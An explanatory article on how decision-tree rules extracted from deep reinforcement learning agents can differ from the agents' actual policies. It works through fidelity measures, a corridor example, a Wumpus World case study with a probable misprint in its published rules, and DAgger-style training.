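# How decision-tree rules extracted from a deep reinforcement learning agent differ from the agent's own policy

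## The agent, the tree and what it means for one to match the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. The network's weights, often many thousands of numbers, determine what the agent does, but people can't tell from them why the agent chooses a particular action. A common remedy is to train a second, simpler model to reproduce the agent's choices. This model is often a decision tree, because a person can read a tree as a list of if-then rules. Such a tree is called a *surrogate tree*. People use its rules to describe what the agent does, but the description may not be accurate.

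### A robot in a corridor

For example, suppose a robot works in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 1 and must fetch a parcel from cell 5 and bring it back to cell 1. At each step, the robot can move left, move right or grab.

The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and whether it carries the parcel. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives. In this corridor the two are the same, since the robot senses both its cell and its load. If the corridor had a door that might be locked, and the robot had no sensor for the lock, the lock would be part of the state but not the observation.

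After each action the environment gives the agent a number, the *reward*. In the corridor, the reward is −1 for every step, with a further +20 on delivery, which ends the episode. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. A perfect run takes nine steps (four moves right, one grab and four moves left), so its return is 20 − 9 = 11. Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, with γ slightly below 1, but the corridor example does not. A *policy* is the agent's mapping from what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The best policy here is to go right until cell 5, grab, and go left.

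*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which chooses actions by estimating their Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The network receives the state and outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. For the empty-handed robot in cell 3, the true values, assuming good play afterwards, are 13 for moving right, 12 for a pointless grab that wastes one step, and 11 for moving left, which wastes two. A trained network's outputs are close to these values, but an error of a point or so could change the action.

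During training, the agent occasionally takes a random action, a scheme known as epsilon-greedy exploration. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the one exception to picking the action with the largest value. Anyone who records an agent to explain it should switch exploration off, because otherwise the tree also copies random actions.

### Growing a tree and reading it as rules

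A classification tree applies a series of tests to an input, usually on one feature at a time, until the input reaches a leaf with a class label. In a surrogate tree, the inputs are states and the classes are actions. Each training record pairs a state the agent was observed in with the action it chose there. One perfect run through the corridor yields nine records. In four, the empty-handed robot moves right in cells 1 to 4. In one, it grabs in cell 5. In the other four, the loaded robot moves left from cells 5, 4, 3 and 2.

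The growing algorithm starts with all nine records in one group and looks for the test that best separates the actions. CART, a standard algorithm for the purpose, commonly scores a group by its *Gini impurity*,

$$G = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of records in the group with action $a$. The impurity is zero when every record has the same action. For the nine records it is 1 − (4/9)² − (4/9)² − (1/9)², or about 0.59. The test "is the robot carrying the parcel?" produces a group of four lefts, with impurity 0, and a group of four rights and a grab, with impurity 0.32. Weighted by group size, that comes to 0.18. No test on the cell number gets below 0.49, so the load becomes the first test. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group and never goes back to reconsider an earlier test. Here one more test, "is the robot in cell 5?", separates the grab from the four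 rights, and growth stops because every leaf is pure.

Records from real agents seldom separate this cleanly by action, and a tree that grows until every leaf is pure can become enormous. Analysts therefore cap the depth, which is the number of tests between root and leaf, and set a minimum number of records per leaf. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, allowed a depth of 36 and required ten records per leaf for agents in a small grid game. When a limit stops growth at a leaf with mixed records, the leaf takes the majority action and the tree drops the others there. If the corridor tree is capped at a single test, the empty-handed leaf holds four rights and one grab, so the tree outputs "right" for all five records, including the one where the agent grabbed.

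Each path from the root to a leaf reads as one *rule*. The uncapped corridor tree has three:

- If the robot carries the parcel, it moves left.
- If the robot is empty-handed and in cell 5, it grabs.
- If the robot is empty-handed and in cells 1 to 4, it moves right.

Every test sends an input down exactly one branch, and every branch ends in a leaf, so exactly one rule applies to each state. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, counted this complete coverage as an advantage over methods that build up rules one by one and then have trouble finding the inputs they have missed. But the rules also cover states where the agent never acts. The rule for the loaded robot, for example, includes cell 1, where the agent never makes a decision because delivery has ended the episode. The written rule does not distinguish that part from the part the agent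 follows on every run.

### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which tree and agent choose the same action. Write $T(s)$ for the tree's action in state $s$, $\pi(s)$ for the agent's, and $d(s)$ for the probability of $s$ under the chosen distribution. Then

$$F_d(T,\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\,\mathbf{1}[T(s) = \pi(s)],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the actions match and 0 when they do not. (For continuous states an integral replaces the sum.)

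The obvious candidate for $d$ is the agent's *visited states*, weighted by how often it reaches them. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, define this distribution as an average over the steps of an episode. With $H$ steps, and $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$,

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} d_t^{\pi}(s).$$

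In the corridor, this puts a weight of 1/9 on each of the nine states of a perfect run. The one-test tree matches the agent in eight of them, so its fidelity is 89%. Weighting all ten combinations of cell and load equally adds the loaded robot in cell 1. The network outputs Q-values for that state too, although training never corrected them. If the largest happens to be the one for "grab", the same tree matches the agent in eight of ten states, and its fidelity is 80%.

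So a fidelity figure means little unless one knows the distribution $d$, which is often set implicitly by the choice of test set. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) averages agreement over 20,000 held-out state-action pairs, so $d$ depends on the process that produced those pairs. Craven explicitly wanted test examples from the true distribution of the data, so that each kind of input would count as often as it really occurs.

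A tree with high fidelity can still fail at the task. When the one-test tree drives the robot, the robot moves right until it reaches cell 5, then keeps pushing against the wall. The tree agrees with the agent in eight decisions out of nine, but the robot never delivers a parcel. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a milder case in a tree that copies an agent balancing a pole on a cart. On the same recorded states, the tree's output rose and fell with the agent's, although the tree could choose from only a handful of force levels. When the tree drove the cart, it rapidly flipped the force back and forth where the agent had applied smooth, damped corrections.

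A surrogate can also play well without matching its agent closely. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fitted simple surrogates to agents that play Atari games. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched its agent in only 54.7% of decisions but scored slightly higher than the agent did. In MsPacman, a logistic regression matched its agent in 82.9% of decisions but played poorly. Despite its score, the RoadRunner tree is close to useless as an explanation of its agent, since it picks a different action almost half the time. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) treats some form of fidelity as the right measure when the aim is to interpret the agent.

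Fidelity can also be high simply because the agent repeats the same action. *ReShap* (2026), which reports action agreement separately from return, left out some of its logistic regressions because the agent's recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A tree with only one leaf would have perfect fidelity on those recordings.

A tree's readability usually falls as its fidelity rises. In the multi-agent study just mentioned for its held-out pairs, a tree of depth 15 has about 1,801 leaves per agent. Each leaf is a rule, and the rules draw on 50 input features. At depth 20 there are about 4,201 leaves. A program that checks the tree for unsafe behaviour can work through that many rules, but a person will not. The study also counts how often the tree's tests use each feature, and distance to the nearest target is the most common, at 18% of splits. It calls this count an interpretable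 audit trail, but the count only summarises the tree and doesn't show what the individual rules are.

### From trained classifiers to agents

The idea is older than deep learning. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN that grew trees from networks trained to classify things such as heart patients and stretches of DNA. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data as they descend, because each test divides the records again. TREPAN avoids this by making up new inputs and asking the network to label them. It also spends its effort where the tree is most often wrong, by expanding the node with the largest value of

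$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$ times the estimated share of those on which tree and network disagree. With at most 15 internal nodes, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples across four data sets. Craven and Shavlik reported fidelity separately from accuracy on the true labels, and they counted nodes and symbols as a substitute for comprehensibility, which they found hard to measure.

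Most work on extracting trees from reinforcement learning agents has appeared since 2018, when Bastani and colleagues published their VIPER method, but Craven had already extracted one in 1996. He used a Q-learning network that controlled elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building by choosing whether each car should stop or continue. He ran the network for 30 simulated hours, saved 16,623 state-action pairs and extracted a tree with only four internal nodes. The tree's fidelity was 89.4% under the kind of traffic the network had trained on, and 90.8% and 91.9% under two other kinds.

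Craven plotted the network's two Q-values for a sample of states and found that the disagreements clustered where the values were nearly equal. Where the network clearly preferred one action, the tree almost always chose it. By the network's own estimates, then, most of the 10% disagreement involved decisions that hardly mattered, and Craven suggested giving such trees a third label, "either". This finding comes from only one controller. In the corridor, the one-test tree gets just one decision wrong, but the delivery depends on that decision.

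Two decades later, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) returned to the query-based approach and included control policies among its test cases. On mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the paper's tree reached 81.3% fidelity, compared with 78.6% for plain CART.

Since then the surrogate tree has become a standard tool. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of play, or one action. Surrogate trees explain whole policies, as do summaries that show selected stretches of play. The largest group of whole-policy works, 88 in all, puts the policy itself into readable form. Of these, 54 train a readable policy from the start and 34 fit a readable surrogate to an opaque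 one. Trees are the most common form of surrogate, used in 17 of the 34 works, and all but one of those 17 date from 2018 or later.

The split between the 54 and the 34 matters because rules are certain to give the action the agent takes only when the readable policy is itself the agent. A surrogate is a separate model, so its tree may contain rules that the agent never follows, and the agent may often make decisions that no rule in the tree describes.

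Even with both faults removed, a tree fitted only to recorded states and actions would describe the agent's behaviour, not the computation that produces it. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) distinguishes *pedagogical* extraction, which treats the network as a black box, from *decompositional* extraction, which uses the network's internal structure. Such a tree is pedagogical, as is TREPAN. One corridor network might compute the distance to the parcel, and another might have memorised an answer for each input. If they choose the same actions, they produce the same nine records and the same three rules.

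## A full extraction in a small game, and what the rules got wrong

Following one extraction from start to finish helps show where the two faults come from. Pawlicki and colleagues published one in *TASK Quarterly* in December 2025 (in an issue dated 2024), using a game small enough to check by hand. They trained three deep Q-network agents, wrote a fourth agent as explicit logic rules, recorded all four playing, fitted a decision tree to each, and printed every rule.

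Near the end of the paper, they warn that an agent may never execute some of the extracted rules, and that the rules may leave out decisions it makes often. They call the rules a "partial and potentially biased snapshot" of the policy, but don't report how often either fault occurs. Readers can check for both faults using the printed rules, especially for the logic agent, because the paper also prints the rules that this agent actually follows.

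### The game and the four agents

Wumpus World is a textbook exercise in reasoning under uncertainty. The agent explores a cave laid out as a 4×4 grid. One cell holds gold, one holds a monster called the Wumpus, and three hold pits. The agent starts in the top-left corner and wins by fetching the gold and climbing out where it started. It dies if it enters a pit or the Wumpus's cell, and it loses if it hasn't won within 100 steps.

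The agent can't see into neighbouring cells. It perceives a breeze next to a pit, a stench next to the Wumpus, glitter in the cell with the gold, a bump after it walks into a wall, and a scream after its arrow kills the Wumpus. Its observations also include its position, whether it holds the gold, and whether it is at the entrance. Its six actions are to move forward, turn left, turn right, grab, climb and shoot its single arrow. The game never places a hazard in the four cells of the top-left corner, so the first steps are safe.

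A breeze shows only that some neighbouring cell holds a pit. To find out which one, the agent has to remember and combine what it perceived in several cells. The logic agent, written in the programming language Prolog, records every cell it has visited and rules out hazards by elimination. It uses this record to grade each neighbouring cell as good, medium, risky or deadly.

The three learned agents use the same network design, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the same discount factor, γ = 0.9. The baseline agent gets +1,000 for escaping with the gold, −1,000 for dying, −5 for walking into a wall and −1 for every step. The explorative agent gets +10,000 for escaping, −100 for dying and −50 for hitting a wall, along with larger rewards for entering new cells. The memory agent gets the same rewards as the explorative agent and also keeps three maps of where it has met stench, breeze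 and walls, which add 179 inputs to its network.

Pawlicki and colleagues tested all four on the same 10,000 random caves, 1.87% of which had no path to the gold.

| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Extracted rules | Conditions per rule (mean) | Rules matched with the logic agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.54% | 71.74% | 12 | 3.92 | 4 |
| Explorative | 38.03% | 78.98% | 12 | 3.67 | 5 |
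| Memory | 45.22% | 85.15% | 13 | 4.31 | 7 |
| Logic | 50.75% | 100% | 9 | 3.89 | – |

Win rates alone can't show whether two agents follow the same policy, which is a good reason to look at their rules. In *Neural network agents trained by declarative programming tutors*, Dobrosolski, Szymański and colleagues (2024) compared other Wumpus World agents. A Prolog agent won 61% of games and a deep Q-network won 56%. When they modified the task, the Prolog agent's win rate fell to 5% and the network's only to 46%, which suggests that the two played quite differently despite their similar scores.

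### From recorded games to rules

Pawlicki and colleagues had each agent play a set of games and recorded every observation and the action that followed. They trained decision trees on 80% of these records and tested them on the other 20%. Wherever both branches of a split ended in the same action, they replaced the split with a single leaf, which shortens the rules without changing any output. The printed rules also merge left and right turns into one action, "turn".

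On the held-out records, each of the four trees matched the agent's action about 70% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often each agent took each action, so it is hard to tell how much better this is than a single-leaf tree, which always predicts the most common action. Other measures are better than raw accuracy for this reason.

Pawlicki and colleagues attribute the missing 30% to imperfect extraction and to the agent's policy, which "is not deterministic" and may depend on complex input patterns. The claim about determinism is odd, since a trained Q-network that always takes the action with the largest value is deterministic. Perhaps exploration was still on during recording, though they don't say. In training, the exploration rate never fell below 10%. At that rate, random picks among six actions would change about 8% of decisions, which could explain part of the gap but not most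 of it. The logic agent also has no random element, yet its tree does no better than the others.

A likelier cause is the input to the trees. The printed rules use only seven yes-or-no features: breeze, stench, glitter, bump, scream, holding the gold and being at the entrance. They don't use the agent's position, the direction it faces, the logic agent's record of visited cells or the memory agent's maps. With seven features there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and no path can have more than seven tests, so the depth limit of 36 had no effect. A larger tree could hardly do better, so 70% is probably close to the *fidelity ceiling*, the highest fidelity any tree can reach with the given features.

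The records are also skewed toward games that ran to the 100-step limit. The logic agent never died, so every game it failed to win lasted 100 steps, as it could no longer prove any new cell safe and kept moving between cells it had already visited. Its wins took 22.85 steps on average. If the recorded games were like the test games, an average game contributed 0.5075 × 22.85 ≈ 11.6 records from wins and 0.4925 × 100 ≈ 49.3 from losses. About 81% of the records would then come from games in which the agent got stuck. For each learned agent, around 40% of games ended with the agent alive but without a win, and these games supply more than half of its records even if every death came at the last possible step. Since each leaf gives its majority action, the rules mostly describe what the agents do when they are making no progress.

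### The logic agent as a control

The logic agent's policy is a published chain of rules. At each step, the agent goes down the chain and takes the action paired with the first condition that holds. Readers can therefore tell whether a strange extracted rule reflects a strange policy or a bad tree, which is hard to do with a neural agent.

| Condition, in order | Action | What the agent needs to evaluate it | In the extracted rules? |
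|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the gold at the entrance | climb | current observation | yes |
| Glitter | grab | current observation | yes |
| Wumpus certainly ahead | shoot | memory and direction | no |
| Wall ahead | turn | memory and direction | only right after a bump |
| Good cell ahead | move | memory and direction | no |
| Good cell next to the agent | turn | memory and direction | no |
| Medium cell ahead, then medium cell next to it | move, turn | memory and direction | no |
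| Risky cell ahead, then risky cell next to it | move, turn | memory and direction | no |
| Deadly cell ahead | move | memory and direction | no |
| None of the above | turn | – | no |

The nine extracted rules are much simpler. In the situations that can arise in the game, they come down to this:

- After a bump, turn.
- On glitter, grab.
- At the entrance, climb with the gold and turn without it.
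- Anywhere else, turn if there is a breeze or a stench, and move forward if there is neither.

The rules for climbing and grabbing are right. Pawlicki and colleagues found no other actions mixed into those leaves, which is expected because these decisions depend only on the current observation.

The extracted rules leave out shooting. The agent shoots only when it is certain where the Wumpus is, which is rare, and in every leaf some other action is more common. The extracted rules are also the same for finding the gold and carrying it home, except at the entrance. In the real chain, a "good" cell is a safe unvisited one during the search and an already visited one on the way back.

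The rule for breeze and stench is the most misleading. The real chain contains no rule for turning at a breeze, although Pawlicki and colleagues read the extracted rule as caution, with the agent tending to turn towards a safer cell when it senses danger. In a breezy cell, as in a quiet one, the agent turns if the cell it wants lies to the side or behind. It then moves forward, and every stay in a breezy cell ends with that step unless the game runs out first. The extracted rules don't include the step. The paper confirms that moving forward also occurred in other leaves, where it was not the most common action. So one of the two faults is real for this agent, since it often walks out of breezy and smelly cells and no extracted rule describes this.

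The original policy here is itself a short list of rules, yet the gap between tree and policy is about as large as it is for the learned agents. This gap exists because the tree's inputs don't include what those rules refer to. So the gap for a learned agent doesn't necessarily mean that its neural network's policy is too complex for a short list of rules.

The paper offers less on rules that an agent never executes. Such rules are unlikely here because each leaf holds at least ten of the agent's recorded decisions. But some rules cover very few cases. Two of the memory agent's thirteen rules are for moving forward after a bump, and Pawlicki and colleagues count only about 900 such cases among 200,000 (0.45%). In the printed list, these two rules look as important as the other eleven.

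The baseline agent's list has a rule for turning after a bump when there is a stench, no breeze and no gold in hand. According to the paper, this agent turned after only 83 of 2,030 bumps and kept walking into the wall after the rest. Pawlicki and colleagues suggest that it accepts the small penalty for the wall to avoid the risk of a pit, and the rewards support this explanation. Each push carries a penalty of 1 for the step and 5 for the wall. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty for pushing indefinitely is about 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60, leaving aside the penalty at step 100, while the penalty for death is 1,000. For the explorative agent, the total for pushing is at least 51 / (1 − 0.9) = 510 and the penalty for death is only 100, so it has good reason to stop pushing.

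The explorative agent's rules don't include bumps, which the paper takes as a sign that the agent may have learned to avoid walls. That is possible, but a tree also omits a feature when the most common action is the same with or without it. An agent that often bumped into walls and carried on as before would produce the same rules.

### Running the rules by hand

Another way to test a rule set is to let it play. In this *closed-loop test*, the tree chooses the actions, and its choices determine what it observes next. For the logic agent's nine rules, the test can be done by hand.

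In the start cell there is no breeze, stench or glitter, and the agent has not bumped into anything and holds no gold. Only one rule applies, the one for being at the entrance without the gold, and its action is "turn". Turning changes the direction the agent faces, but direction is not one of the seven features, so the same rule applies again and the agent keeps turning until step 100. The rules therefore can't win in any cave, while the agent they came from wins half of its games.

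The rule is probably still a fair summary of the records. The entrance is a corner, so when the agent wanders back into it, it arrives facing a wall and needs one or two turns before it can leave with a single step forward. Across many such visits, turns outnumber steps forward. A rule that keeps only the more common action therefore omits the step the agent needs to leave.

This run assumes that each leaf always gives its majority action, which is how the printed rules read. If each leaf instead chose its action at random, in the proportions found in the records, the agent would eventually leave the corner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) illustrates the general problem with the example of an agent that has to reach a printer but can't tell some parts of a building apart. If it always takes the same action wherever things look like the hall, it needs infinitely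 many steps on average. Without memory, its best policy there is to go east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.6, and west otherwise. With memory, it can do better by working out which part of the building it is in.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a starker example. To reach the goal, an agent has to take different actions in two states that look the same, so any deterministic policy that uses only the current observation reaches the goal with probability zero.

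The logic agent is deterministic and gets by because it remembers. Its tree is deterministic too but has no memory, so it gets stuck.

The other three rule sets also fail under the same assumption. The memory agent's rules give "turn" at the start, so an agent following them never leaves the corner. The baseline and explorative agents' rules begin by moving forward, but once the action is "turn", it stays "turn", because turning changes neither breeze nor stench. An agent following either set can only walk in a straight line and then turn in place, so it never gets back to the entrance with the gold. None of the four printed rule sets can therefore win a game, although the original agents win between 31.54% and 50.75% of games and the trees agree with them in about 70% of recorded decisions.

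### A probable misprint in the memory agent's rules

Exactly one rule of a decision tree should apply to each input, but the memory agent's thirteen rules, as printed, violate this requirement in two ways.

The printed rules conflict with each other. When the agent is away from the entrance, holds the gold, and perceives no breeze, stench, glitter, bump or scream, one rule gives "move" and another gives "turn". This is an ordinary situation on the way back to the entrance. Similar conflicts occur when the agent doesn't have the gold and has just perceived a bump or a scream.

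The printed rules also don't cover the case where there is a stench but no breeze and no glitter, which occurs whenever the agent stands near the Wumpus with no pit or gold close by. Of the 128 possible inputs, 16 have no rule and six have two rules with different actions.

Anyone who receives an extracted rule set can run a quick version of this check. With yes-or-no features, each condition halves the inputs a rule applies to, so a rule with $k$ conditions takes up $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. For $n$ rules read off one tree, the shares must add up to one:

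$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{-k_i} = 1.$$

The logic agent's nine rules pass this check. One rule has one condition, two have three, two have four and four have five, so the sum is 1/2 + 2/8 + 2/16 + 4/32 = 1. The memory agent's thirteen rules fail because they add up to 15/16. Any sum other than one proves that there is an error, but rules that add up to one can still be wrong, since an overlap and a gap can cancel out.

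The most likely explanation is an error in copying the rules into the paper. Two small changes repair the list. One four-condition rule gives "turn" when there is no breeze, stench or glitter and the agent does not hold the gold. It should probably apply when there is a stench but no breeze or glitter. The seven-condition rule that ends in "turn" should probably require that the agent does *not* hold the gold. With these changes, the thirteen rules form a proper tree, and the average number of conditions per rule falls from 57/13 (4.38) to 56/13 (4.31), the figure given in the paper.

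So the error is probably in the printed list, not the tree. But a reader who trusted the list could conclude that the memory agent does not respond to a stench, when in the repaired tree it turns.

### Matching rules by their conditions

Pawlicki and colleagues wanted to know how similar the learned agents are to the logic agent, and they answered by comparing rules in pairs. For the sets of conditions $A$ and $B$ of two rules, they computed the Jaccard similarity,

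$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of conditions the rules share divided by the number that appear in either. They counted a match at 0.6 or more. Their description mentions only the conditions, but the published counts of four matches for the baseline agent and five for the explorative agent come out only if the actions have to agree as well. On that reading, the memory agent's rules give six matches as printed and the published seven after the repair, which is further evidence of a misprint.

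The paper reports that matches rise from four to five to seven along with the win rate, and it infers that the better agents reason more like the logic agent. The measure is too weak to support this. For example, the baseline agent's rules include "no stench and glitter, so grab". The logic agent's closest rule is "no bump, no breeze, not at the entrance, no stench and glitter, so grab". The two rules share two of five conditions, so their similarity is 0.4 and they don't count as a match. But under both trees, the agent grabs the gold when it sees it. The rules differ because the growing algorithm happened to pick its tests in a different order.

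The opposite error is more serious. The logic agent's rule for moving forward has five conditions: no bump, no breeze, no stench, no glitter and not at the entrance. The memory agent has a "move" rule with the same five conditions and two more, that it doesn't hold the gold and has just heard a scream. The similarity is 5/7, or 0.71, so the pair counts as a match. But the scream lasts for only one step, after the Wumpus dies, so when the other six conditions hold, there is nearly always no scream. The memory tree then gives "turn" and the logic tree gives "move".

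In the 1990s, Turney objected in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* to comparing trees by how they are written. Such a measure depends on the chosen notation and can count two logically equivalent trees as different. Turney proposed giving both trees the same inputs and counting how often their outputs agree, with all possible inputs weighted equally.

The printed rules are enough to compare the actions the trees choose. If we exclude the steps right after a bump or a scream, only 14 combinations of features can occur in the game. Two of these are at the entrance, with and without the gold, and twelve are elsewhere. The repaired memory tree gives the same action as the logic tree in 13 of them, the baseline tree in 12 and the explorative tree in 11. The baseline tree is therefore closer to the logic tree than the explorative tree is when we count matching actions, but further from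 it when we count matching rules. The order by matching actions is the same over all 128 inputs.

Weighting every combination equally also understates how often the memory tree and the logic tree differ in play. They differ only in a quiet cell without the gold, but an agent exploring the cave spends much of its time in such cells.

Even a better comparison of the trees would compare surrogates, not the agents themselves. Suppose the two trees agreed everywhere, and each matched its own agent in 70% of decisions on a common set of states. The agents could still differ in up to 60% of their decisions, because each could depart from its tree in a different 30% of the states.

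In larger caves, the logic agent and the memory agent had more matching rules but less similar results. Pawlicki and colleagues compared the two agents on grids from 4×4 to 7×7. The number of matched rules rose from 7 to 16, which they took as a sign that the memory agent's behaviour becomes more rule-like in complex environments. But the memory agent's win rate fell from 43.66% to 15.21%, while the logic agent's rose from 49.99% to 64.43%. Part of the rise in matches comes from longer rule lists. The logic agent's list grew from 7 rules to 13 and the memory agent's from 15 to 17, so there were more pairs that could match.

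These figures also differ from the earlier ones for the same 4×4 grid. The logic agent has 9 rules and the memory agent 13 in the main comparison, but they have 7 and 15 in the comparison across grid sizes. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The win rates also differ slightly, which suggests separate runs, and the memory agent may have been a newly trained one. But the logic agent's policy is hand-written and presumably didn't change, so its drop from 9 rules to 7 must come from the recorded games or from the fitting of the tree.

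Decision trees are prone to changing structure when their training data changes. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) compared a tree fitted to half of a medical dataset on sarcoma tumours with one fitted to all of it. With ordinary cross-validation, the distance between the two structures was 11.21% of the maximum possible for trees of that depth. A method designed for stability reduced it to 0.18%. Turney had seen the same problem in factories, where engineers used trees to find the causes of low yield. The engineers lost confidence in the trees when new batches of data from the same process produced radically different ones, even though the trees predicted well.

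## Choosing the states on which the tree is trained

A surrogate tree can change when it is trained on a second batch of recorded games, and it can change far more when the analyst deliberately records the agent in a different kind of state. A tree of limited size matches the agent best in the kinds of states that appear most often in its training records. The tree still gives an action for states with no records, but no data supports that action. The choice of states therefore largely determines where the rules differ from the agent's policy.

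### Recording the agent's own episodes

The simplest method, used by Pawlicki and colleagues, fits the tree to a log of the agent's own play. Every rule is then based on decisions the agent made, and the log contains the most records for common situations. The method also works with old logs when nobody can run the agent any more.

Sample-based rule extraction can work very well. In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested it on a hand-written policy for mountain car, so they knew the correct rules in advance. The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. At the start of an episode, when the car is still, the policy pushes right if the car's position is at most −0.4887 and left otherwise. The extracted tree has a different structure but almost the same rules. Its tests can't check whether the velocity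 is exactly zero, so it uses a narrow band of velocities from −0.000003 to 0.000006, within which it splits the position at −0.4880.

The same procedure failed on Pendulum, where a motor has to swing a pendulum up and balance it upside down. No tree of readable depth matched the trained agent's score. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure to two problems with recorded episodes.

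One problem is oversampling. A good agent swings the pendulum up quickly and holds it there for the rest of the episode, so most records come from a small region around the upright position. These nearly identical records outweigh the few from the swing-up, which the pendulum needs to reach that position. The other problem is that a good agent avoids bad states, so its episodes don't show what it would do in them. When the tree's actions lead to such a state, the tree applies whichever rule happens to extend that far, and the resulting action is often wrong.

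How serious these problems are depends on what the rules are for. If they only have to describe what the agent usually does, a training set made up mostly of balancing states is fair, because the agent spends most of its time balancing. But a small tree may then leave out the swing-up. Leaving out bad states doesn't distort such a description either, though a reader can't tell from a printed rule where the recorded states end.

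Engelhardt and colleagues compared training the tree on recorded episodes with training it on two other sets of states, each labelled with the agent's actions. The first set contained random points in a box around the states the agent had visited. The second contained states the tree reached when it acted in the environment. Each scheme used about 30,000 records. The table gives the smallest depth at which a tree reached the score required to solve the task, with ">10" where no tree up to depth 10 did.

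| Task | Agent's episodes | Random points in a box | Episodes plus the tree's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 1 | >10 | 1 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole with swing-up | >10 | >10 | 7 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | >10 | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
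| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The clear improvement in the last column is for *oblique* trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of all features with a threshold. Few readers would call such a test an explanation. One printed CartPole rule, for example, tests whether 4.904 times the cart's position, minus 0.183 times its velocity, plus 19.15 times the pole's angle, plus 1.52 times the pole's angular velocity, is at most −0.0003. With ordinary trees, which test one feature at a time, training on the tree's own states helped much less. Only Pendulum became solvable at a lower depth, 7 instead of more than 10.

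The comparison also measures return, not fidelity. In six of the seven tasks, at least one tree from the last column matched or beat its agent's score. On mountain car with continuous force, the tree with a single test scored best, and the scores of deeper trees fell towards the agent's slightly lower score. Engelhardt and colleagues attribute this to the extra depth, which lets a tree reproduce the agent's imperfections. A tree meant to explain the agent needs to reproduce those imperfections.

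### Adding the states the tree reaches

Behavioural cloning trains the tree to copy a fixed set of recorded decisions. Its weakness is that when the tree acts on its own, each mistake changes which states come next. If a tree matches the agent in 95% of decisions and its errors are independent, the chance that it matches the agent 100 times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An even chance would require 99.3% agreement. Real errors are not independent. They may cluster in a few states, which makes flawless runs more common, but one error can also lead to a state that the records don't contain, where further errors are likely.

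Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound for the worst case. Let an episode have $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the tree $T$ departs from the agent $\pi$ in a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions, measured on the *agent's* visited states, then

$$J(T) \le J(\pi) + H^2\varepsilon.$$

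The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of $H$ steps and can spoil up to $H$ steps after it. The bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the episode length. With 100 steps and 5% disagreement, the bound allows an extra cost of 500, which guarantees nothing because an episode can't cost more than 100.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a surrogate tree, it works as follows:

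1. Record the agent's own episodes and fit a first tree to them.
2. Let the tree choose the actions, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent which action it would take in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to all earlier records, fit a new tree to the whole set, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The agent may choose some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor first tree wastes time in states that a better tree will never reach. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents the method as behavioural cloning with a loop that collects corrections.

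Now let $\varepsilon$ be the share of disagreement on the states that the *tree* visits. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over right afterwards. Then

$$J(T) \le J(\pi) + uH\varepsilon.$$

If $u$ is 1, the extra cost for 100 steps and 5% disagreement is at most 5. The guarantee for the policy that DAgger returns adds a constant to this bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. The bound grows linearly with $H$ only if $u$ stays small as episodes get longer, as it does when the agent can recover from a mistake within a few steps. When one mistake loses all later reward, as when a pole falls over, $u$ grows with $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also needs a convex loss, and Bastani and colleagues point out that decision trees don't have one. DAgger is still a sensible procedure for trees, but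 the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

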